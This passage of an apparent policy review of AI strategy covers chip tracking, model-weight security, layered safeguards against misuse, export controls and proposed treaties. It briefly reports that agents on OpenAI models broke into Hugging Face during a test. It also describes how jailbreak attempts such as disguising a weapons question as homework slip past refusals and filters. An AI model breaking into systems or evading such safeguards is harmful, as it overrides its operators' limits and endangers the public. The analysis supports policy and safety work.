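Some critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for a backdoor into encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, replied in AI Frontiers that a timed message would reveal nothing about what a customer was doing with the chip. This seems right about the message itself. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* objects instead that the feature could give hackers another way in.

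China is also suspicious of chip tracking. Its cyber regulator met Nvidia over claims that the company's chips contained location tracking and a remote off-switch, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). This is awkward for Hendrycks and colleagues, who hope that China will guard its own AI chips if the United States starts treating chips like fissile material. They have in mind the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical weapons material in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. China's cooperation would matter because American licences do not cover Chinese chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman. China would probably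 rather track those chips itself than let Americans track the ones it buys.

### Information security

Anyone who copies a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, can run the model, remove its safeguards and adapt it for harmful uses. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect their weights from well-funded terrorist groups and from insiders who might leak them on principle. Some people in the field do think that AI should be free of human control. Rich Sutton, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, has said that "succession to AI is inevitable".

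Much of the advice is ordinary office security, such as multi-factor logins, automatic screen locks, and limiting access to the weights to staff who need it. A more unusual suggestion is that developers announce they have hidden backdoors in their models, true or not, so that a thief could not trust a stolen copy. Governments would share what they know about hackers' methods and require companies to let testers try to break in. They would also relax the anti-discrimination rules that limit background checks on staff, which would surely be controversial.

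*Superintelligence Strategy* advises developers against trying to keep out a superpower's spies, since closing off every route could take years of extreme focus. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and that many other staff could not easily pass government vetting. Dismissing all these people would drive talent abroad, and a company would still have to move everyone else to an isolated site. Under MAIM, such secrecy could also alarm other governments and make them quicker to attack.

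Hendrycks and colleagues also think a public leak may be much worse than theft by a superpower. A leak would let terrorists obtain the model, and nobody can recall it once its weights are public.

In a 2024 RAND report, Sella Nevo and colleagues describe 38 ways to attack model weights and five levels of security for protecting them. Level three should stop criminal gangs and insiders, level four should stop the standard operations of leading intelligence services, and level five should stop even their top-priority operations. The target that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is closest to level three. A developer might reach level four, and make theft much harder for a superpower, without dismissing its foreign staff.

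Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted something like the top level of security. In "Situational Awareness" he argued that American laboratories were in effect handing their most important discoveries to China, and that they had to start improving security at once because it would take a long time. The two sides want different levels of security partly because they want different outcomes. If the United States is trying to reach superintelligence well ahead of China, a stolen model could wipe out its lead, but someone who wants the great powers to stay roughly equal has less reason to mind the theft.

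But the lower standard may not serve even Hendrycks and colleagues' purposes. They count small pariah states as rogue actors, and they note that North Korea has stolen billions through hacking. Security that could stop a terrorist group might not stop North Korea. If a superpower stole a model, the rest of the world would also be relying on it to guard its copy.

### AI security

Even if nobody steals a model, a customer may misuse it. Developers can train the model to refuse requests for help with terrorism and use separate filters to check users' requests and the model's answers. They can also build in "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal processing involves weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025 that some systems combining these methods had withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them before one succeeded.

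Each layer of safeguards is meant to catch dangerous requests that the others miss. If three safeguards each missed one dangerous request in ten, and failed independently, only one in a thousand would get past all three. In practice, they probably do not fail independently. A weapons question disguised as homework might get past both the model and the filters, and the extra layers would then add very little protection.

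Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate research. A virologist may need to ask the very questions that a filter should block, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose identity checks, known in banking as know-your-customer rules. New anonymous accounts would have the strictest limits, and verified researchers could get more access. The company could close the account of anyone who tried to bypass the safeguards, and the identity check would make it hard for that person to open another. Hendrycks and colleagues would also lift some safeguards for business customers, which would leave much of the checking to employers.

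"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments test the safeguards too, because much of what is known about weapons of mass destruction is classified. Officials would check whether a model could help a non-expert make a weapon, or make the work much easier for an expert. Testers could do this by hand, so governments would not need to wait for reliable automated tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the law should presume a developer partly responsible if someone uses its AI to cause a catastrophe, which would give the developer a reason to keep improving its safeguards. They prefer this to licensing AI developers as governments license nuclear plants, because good practice in AI changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. The incentive would be weaker for the worst disasters. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a developer has less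 reason to prevent damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

### A ban on publishing expert-level virology models

These safeguards depend on the developer controlling the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anybody can strip out the refusals and run the model without filters or identity checks. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international agreement not to release the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. Developers could still publish less capable models and offer the dangerous ones through a service they control.

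*Superintelligence Strategy* singles out virology because an engineered pathogen can spread by itself and is hard to control, even for the state that made it. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a sign that rival states can agree on limits in this area. The convention has no inspection system, but a ban on releasing dangerous models would be easier to monitor in one respect, since publishing a model's weights is a public act. A release can't be undone, however, so the ban would need to require testing beforehand.

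States would also have to agree on what counts as expert skill. In early 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that some leading models without biological safeguards outscored experts on numerous virology tests. But growing a virus takes laboratory skills that a written test may not measure. A threshold based on written tests would cover more models and be easier to apply than one based on laboratory work, which would need slow and expensive trials. Supporters of the hands-off position would reject either threshold because they think open models help defenders more than attackers.

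### What governments and developers had adopted by late 2026

Lawmakers had given chips the most attention. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes a bill that would have required location checks on exported chips within 180 days. A House committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025).

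The revised text, which one of its sponsors offered for the House defence bill in June, is looser. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives the Commerce Department a year and a choice of methods. The department could accept periodic audits, a reliable company's statement that every chip is accounted for, timed messages to a landmark server, or any other method that gave it enough confidence. It could also keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it, much as Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. But the text does not direct the department to require chips that shut down in the wrong country, and it does not cover chips inside the United States. The department could also waive the rules if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

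In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects that inspections are optional and need not be random. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips back in time. The criticism is fair, though the department could choose to inspect unannounced.

The act was close to becoming law in early December. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's defence bill included it, and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. The last lawmaker whose approval was needed then agreed to include it in the final bill, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the final bill, but they have passed a defence bill every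 year for half a century. The Senate had separately passed a scheme in May to encourage whistleblowers to report illegal chip exports, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

Townhall quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association as calling the act's security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that Nvidia had said software-based checks were technically feasible, and that prototypes already worked on its H100 chips. Nvidia has since weakened the industry's case further. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence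 tool. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that a program on the customer's servers sends data to Nvidia, which judges each chip's location partly from message delays. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections. Nvidia had not given a start date or specified penalties for customers who refuse.

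These measures are mostly about China. The Huizenga text concerns chips diverted to countries under an American arms embargo, including Iran and North Korea, but has no separate provision for terrorist groups.

Information security has advanced mainly through developers' own policies, though some laws now apply. Anthropic raised its security standard in May 2025 to stop attackers without a state's resources. It expressly did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, whom Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models from theft. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, including how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law bars developers from publishing models above a set level of virology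 skill.

Refusal training and filters are standard at the leading American laboratories, and Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations is a strict form of identity check. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test frontier models, largely by agreement with the developers. Attempts to impose liability have had less success. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm if they had neglected precautions. Two members of the US House have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum for developers' safeguards and let states keep laws at least as protective. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that one of the two members published a revised outline on 19 November.

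## Competition: building strength, keeping a lead or seeking a monopoly

The United States has tightened its control of AI chips mainly to stay ahead of China. Most people in Washington share that aim, but they disagree about what a lead is for. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to grow stronger without trying to dominate one another. The Trump administration wants American companies to win and thinks rules would slow them down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to stay far enough ahead that they can take time to be careful. In 2024 a congressional commission wanted the government itself to organise a race to AGI. All of them could support a new chip factory in Arizona, so their policies may look much alike until someone gets close to superintelligence.

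### Strength without a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues think a country can invent a technology and still fall behind by using it badly. Britain introduced tanks in the First World War, but Germany used them better in the Second. A superintelligence might design a perfect missile shield, but its owner would still need factories to build it. A state that gives up the bid for superintelligence can therefore still gain a great deal from ordinary AI, if it has the chips, industry and laws to put it to work.

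Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about chips. Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and they write that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion in the next decade at 10 per cent or more. An invasion could cut off everyone's supply. They expect China to suffer less, because each year it spends about as much on its own chip industry as the United States set aside in total under the CHIPS Act, its 2022 law to subsidise chip factories. They fear that an invasion could turn the West's lead in chips into a decisive Chinese lead in AI.

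*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments subsidise domestic chip factories, although the chips would cost more. Its precedent is the Manhattan Project, which paid for uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge as well as bomb design at Los Alamos. The precedent is a good one, since Oak Ridge cost many times more than Los Alamos. But factories take years to build, and a chip passes through several of them. When Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC showed the first wafer of Blackwell chips made in Arizona in October 2025, it still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. American factories could also make Taiwan less safe. People there call the chip industry a "silicon shield" because it gives other countries a reason to defend the island. Making chips in the United States would reduce the damage an invasion would do to the American economy, and might therefore make an invasion more likely.

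Many countries depend on Chinese manufacturers for key drone parts, which China could withhold in a war, so Hendrycks and colleagues want other suppliers. They also want armies to use AI in cyberattacks and in command, where it can sort through battlefield data faster than officers can. But an officer who is supposed to approve each decision could end up clicking "accept, accept, accept". Hendrycks and colleagues would insist on human approval for attacks that could escalate a conflict and worry less about it for small engagements. Without that approval, a minor AI error might set off a "flash war", much as automated trading made American share prices collapse for a few minutes in 2010.

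Hendrycks and colleagues cite a survey in which 60 per cent of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant visa difficulties. They propose a separate immigration route for AI scientists, which Congress could create without settling the wider immigration debate. This fits their advice on security, since a laboratory that keeps its Chinese researchers needs visas for them.

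Hendrycks and colleagues include the law on AI agents because a legal system can make businesses more willing to trust agents with contracts and money. Much existing law depends on what a person intended, which is hard to establish for software, so they would focus on what the agent does. An agent would have to take reasonable care not to harm the public and avoid saying things it knows to be false. The rule on lying is stricter than the one for people, who may legally tell most lies. The agent would owe its user loyalty and enough information to make decisions. Each agent would carry an identifier linking it to a person or company, so that victims could sue somebody. They would put off any decision on rights for AI, because software can copy itself in seconds and AIs with votes could soon outnumber people.

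Automation could also weaken a country by making it politically unstable. Who gains will depend on what AI still can't do. If building a factory still requires permits and scarce human skills, the people with those skills may take most of the profit. If AI can do almost everything, the owners of datacentres may take it instead. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates to the public, but they worry that a later government might stop the payments, so they would also give each citizen a cryptographic key to a share of the country's compute. Only that citizen could switch on their share or rent it out. This would replace some of the bargaining power workers now have from being able to strike. But a government willing to stop the payments might also cancel the keys, so the scheme may be less durable than they hope.

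The best argument for this kind of competition is that a country can strengthen itself, for example by making its own chips and drones, without threatening its rivals' survival. But Hendrycks and colleagues also write that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, and chips bought to run an economy can also run an intelligence recursion. A country that followed their advice very successfully could therefore alarm its rivals even if it never sought dominance.

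### Few restraints on developers

The Trump administration thinks the United States will grow strong in AI mainly by letting its companies build. America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance and argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the most economic and military power. It proposes removing federal rules that hinder AI, steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, and speeding up permits for datacentres and power plants. It also encourages open-weight models and proposes selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software so that they don't come to depend on China.

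There are serious arguments for this hands-off approach. Regulators don't know which uses of AI will be valuable or dangerous, and a rule written too early may protect large companies that can afford lawyers. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Cheap, widely used AI could also give a country more practical strength than a slightly better model that few people are allowed to use. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about tanks.

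The White House also supported some restraints. Its Action Plan called for evaluations of frontier models' national security risks and for location checks on exported chips, whereas the hands-off position that Hendrycks and colleagues criticise rejects all government tests and chip controls.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, gives the government a more active role. The order told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training scientific models and building AI agents that test hypotheses, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The order compared the country's task to the Manhattan Project, but it describes a programme for using AI in science, and superintelligence is not its stated goal. A Chinese official who read only the comparison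 might well conclude that it is.

In September 2026 Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and had to keep its advantage. His remark that "whoever wins AI wins" leaves unclear what counts as winning. A race for customers and industrial strength has no end point, and the country in second place can still do well. If the race is for superintelligence, the winner might gain a strategic monopoly, and rivals would have reason to treat the race as a threat to their survival. The case for letting companies move fast is much stronger when the race is for customers and industrial strength.

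Ordinary safety rules are also unlikely to end the United States' lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and puts the cost of campaigners' concrete demands at perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. On those figures, the advantage would shrink from 10 times to about 9.8. The estimate is rough and does not cover a pause in development, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for such rules to decide the race. Selling China more chips could easily matter more.

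### A lead large enough to afford caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" urges the United States to race, partly on safety grounds. He thought the size of the country's lead going into an intelligence explosion would matter a great deal. If it were a year or two ahead, it could use some of that time to make its systems safe and still finish first, but if it were only a month or two ahead, every delay for testing would risk defeat. On this view, someone who fears loss of control should want one side to be well ahead.

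Amodei reached a similar conclusion in "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and deny adversaries chips and the machines for making them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. He presented the lead as a way to get a good settlement, because as the coalition grew, China and other opponents would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by continuing to compete.

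Amodei has kept the argument while becoming more worried about the speed of AI progress. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity. He expected the critical period for building very powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", to fall within those years. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that September, called for slower improvement so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. These measures are meant to stop China from overtaking the democracies while they slow down.

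But the US lead may be too short for the plan. Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind. If China kept its pace, a one-year delay would leave the United States about five months behind.

ChinaTalk argues that if American companies slowed down, China would slow down too, because much of its progress comes from following them closely. Besides distilling American models, Chinese laboratories can copy methods that have already worked, buy similar training data and read about promising techniques. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist saving energy by riding behind another, and estimates that without it China would be 13 or 14 months behind. This makes Amodei's plan more plausible, but the argument depends on an estimate that nobody can check directly, and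 a well-funded follower might learn to make progress without a leader.

The length of the lead also depends on compute. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mostly need to avoid wasting it. Anthropic would benefit commercially from measures to protect this lead, because they would hold back the Chinese laboratories it competes with. That is a reason to check its estimates, but it does not refute the argument.

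A more serious difficulty is that China may see no difference between a cautious leader and an ambitious one. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the most powerful AI. Because AI can help to build better AI, he added, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. To Beijing, that would look very much like the strategic monopoly MAIM is supposed to deter. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes China's state-run *Global Times*, which described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Amodei could point to his offer to share the benefits, but China would have to rely on that promise when it was least able to enforce it.

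### How chip controls are supposed to keep the lead

China can't copy a chip factory the way it can copy a published algorithm, which takes only days. If it has fewer advanced chips, it can train fewer large models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. The disadvantage would be greatest in an intelligence recursion, when the number of AIs doing research would depend on how many chips were available to run them. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips partly out of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

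The controls began in 2022, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips, including the H20, that it could still sell in China. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20 as well, which led Nvidia to take a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The government allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in China again that summer.

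In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20, by the measure used in American export rules. The Commerce Department set conditions in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. The chips also had to go through the United States for independent testing and faced a 25 per cent tariff there.

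The US and Chinese governments then held up the sales. Washington approved only small shipments at first. By May it had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, but the companies held back after guidance from Beijing. Sales picked up in the autumn, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from the H200 and related chips in the quarter that ended in October. Even then, Financial Express reports, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That is slightly more AI chips than Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026.

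On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. The day before, the Commerce Department had made it harder for Chinese companies to get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for chips going to a datacentre anywhere that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s, far too few to train a leading model. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the datacentre later serves Chinese customers on that scale.

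In early December 2026 an American company could still apply to sell H200s to China, but Nvidia was not shipping any. The administration had never approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and Congress was close to forbidding them. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills attached to the defence package, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Another of the bills, the Match Act, would press allies to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment for China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that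 such laws would prevent a future president from trading the controls away. Support for such laws had grown after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China.

These reversals came partly from trade politics and lobbying, but there is also a real disagreement about how to keep a lead. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the officials who favoured H200 sales seem to have concluded that selling China older American chips could slow its efforts to make its own, while the best chips stayed out of reach. Huang similarly argued that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve. Amodei wants to deny China the chips now because he expects the next few years to be decisive.

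Whether to sell chips to China therefore depends mainly on timing. If superintelligence is likely within about five years, Huawei's progress in the 2030s matters little, and every H200 sold now helps China in the years that matter most. If the competition will last for decades, it might be worth selling older chips to keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. But that works only if China agrees to buy them, and in 2026 Beijing restricted H200 imports, partly to make companies use domestic chips. Huawei therefore had a protected market even when Washington was willing to sell.

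Chip controls keep the American lead in the short run, but they may also remove one of China's reasons not to attack Taiwan. The fewer Taiwanese-made chips China can buy, the less it would lose if a war stopped the island's factories.

### A state project for superintelligence

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI that would rely on private companies. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and the Pentagon would give their equipment its highest priority rating, so suppliers would have to fill those orders first. The commission described AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That is close to superintelligence, so Hendrycks and colleagues' description of the plan as a project to build superintelligence is fairer than it might seem.

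Aschenbrenner made a much fuller case for government control. He did not think a start-up could safely manage a technology that might decide the fate of nations. He argued that a private laboratory could not keep out Chinese intelligence, and that its chief executive should not command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. In his view, government would bring security, a chain of command and some accountability to voters. He expected officials to take charge by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. A single project could also end the race between American companies, which might leave more time for safety work.

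Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the project as a desert compound that the government supplies with chips under emergency powers. Satellites would easily spot it, and missiles could reach it. Many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, because they make up so much of the field. By the reasoning behind MAIM, China might attack the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues think extreme escalation is the typical outcome. They expect a crisis even if the project stays under control and never produces a superintelligence, because China would still see it as a bid for a monopoly.

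Part of this objection applies only to the desert compound. A government could spread the work across commercial datacentres, as the commission's contracts with companies would allow, and rivals could not easily distinguish these in satellite images from sites that serve ordinary customers. That would make the project harder to find, but it would give rivals more reason to suspect every large datacentre. It also would not protect the project from spies inside the companies.

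Supporters can also answer that the state should defend its project by burying the datacentres and threatening retaliation, much like the alternative to MAIM that Wildeford and Delaney raised. The United States already relies on the threat of retaliation to protect many things it could not physically shield from a missile.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would also be very hard to enlarge if the project later needed ten times as many chips. The cost is probably not decisive, since Meta alone planned to spend up to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026. The delay is a bigger problem, because people who want a national project because they expect superintelligence within a few years can't easily wait several extra years for a bunker.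 Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

A threat of retaliation would take effect sooner, but it works better against missile strikes than against sabotage. China would have to take seriously a threat to answer missiles with missiles. It might take less seriously a threat to start a war over a training run that had failed for no clear reason, if the United States could not prove who was responsible or even that there had been an attack. China could also make the same threat to protect its own project. Each country would then be afraid to attack the other's project, and neither could use sabotage to stop the race.

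In an international version of the state project, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, several countries would develop advanced AI together. It resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. China would have much less reason to attack the project if it were a member, but it would see a consortium of only American allies as much like an American project. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in the international version.

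## Agreed limits: moratoria, treaties and norms of safe development

A project shared by many countries would still be an attempt to build superintelligence. Supporters of agreed limits instead want governments to promise one another not to build it, or at least not until outsiders can check that the work is safe. Most of them worry mainly about losing control of a superintelligence, which would be as dangerous in a friendly country as in a hostile one. Their proposals range from a ban that might last decades to a promise to let auditors into laboratories.

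### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. In 2023 the institute had asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months, but they carried on. A signatory of the new statement stressed in Asia Times that it called for a global ban, not another temporary pause. The statement attracted such a wide range of signatories partly because it left details open, including who would enforce the ban and how anyone would establish that scientists agreed.

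In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that fills in many of those details. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be reason enough for a government to want the treaty, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

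Nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be before training it, so the draft limits computation instead. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

| Computation used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring, using only methods on an approved list |
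| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the maximum, and training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about five times. Companies could keep running existing models but could not train new ones on this scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be fatal.

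To enforce the limits, the coalition of member states would monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. One H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the time that 16 of them would need for a forbidden training run is:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

At half their rated speed, which is more realistic, the chips would take four years, long enough to deter most people from training a large model in secret. The limit on further training is easier to break because the same chips could reach 10²³ FLOP in about five months. A cheat could also spread the work across several small clusters. The draft treats machines that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to find those machines.

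Scher and colleagues do not think tracking new chips and asking owners to declare old ones would be enough, because China and America would each assume the other was hiding some. Intelligence agencies and police would have to look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, tip-offs and inspections. Such a search would go far beyond the location checks that Congress was close to requiring in December 2026, which cover only exported chips.

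The most controversial part of the draft is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the legal maximum would match one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, which is more than it took to train either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. The limit of 16 unmonitored chips would also have to fall, reaching less than one chip after three years. The coalition would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible. They would therefore forbid research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect, but allow work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

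They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research. Governments would interview them, encourage whistleblowers and spy on one another. These measures could probably expose a large secret laboratory, but they would be much less effective against a few people with a good idea, who could test it in small experiments that need no approval.

The United States and China would run the coalition through an executive council, which could add other members later. Both countries would have a veto. A technical body would propose changes to the limits, and in an emergency its director-general could change them immediately for 30 days. The council, which decides by consensus, would also approve short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Read literally, the consensus rule lets either country block an inspection of its own sites, though both could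 still use their own satellites and spies.

Countries outside the treaty could not get AI chips or the machines to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. They would not have to prove the developer's intent, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

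Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a treaty the world would miss out on useful AI, possibly for decades, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might leak secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. If it is decades away, the world would accept surveillance and lose the benefits of AI much sooner than it needed to.

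### Red lines on named capabilities

A less drastic treaty would let development continue until AI could do certain dangerous things. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed several such red lines. Under these, no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, give substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. The first would rule out an intelligence recursion. In September 2025 another group of scientists and public figures asked governments to agree on red lines, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026.

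Some of the lines may have become outdated while governments were considering them. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI gave its November 2026 models its highest rating for cybersecurity. A treaty that adopted the Beijing group's cyber line might have to start by requiring the withdrawal of products already on sale.

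Supporters of agreed limits often suggest an AI inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar for superintelligence in May 2023. The IAEA can report violations but cannot enforce compliance itself. It can only refer them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. An AI inspectorate on the same model could provide evidence that both countries trusted, but it could not force either of them to comply.

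Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is also harder than weighing uranium. Inspectors can find a dangerous capability only once a model has it, so Scher and colleagues want development to stop earlier. Compute limits, however, go out of date as methods improve. For this reason, the rules that Anthropic has proposed for American developers would begin with compute thresholds and eventually replace them with capability thresholds, according to the news site The Decoder. A treaty could use both, requiring an inspection for a large training run and a halt if inspectors find a dangerous capability.

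### Norms of safe development

The loosest limits would let laboratories keep building more capable systems but change how they do it. Under Anthropic's proposal, one fairly detailed example, The Decoder reports that developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, tell a government agency about serious incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers.

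Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a good reason to want rules soon. He complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026, that AI was moving very fast while political institutions moved very slowly. Alex Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, replied that the essay would not prevent a catastrophe, because governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. The attack on Hugging Face supports part of Amadori's objection, since it happened during a test and not through a product on sale. But an evaluator who works inside the laboratory and sees models before release can catch some problems of that kind.

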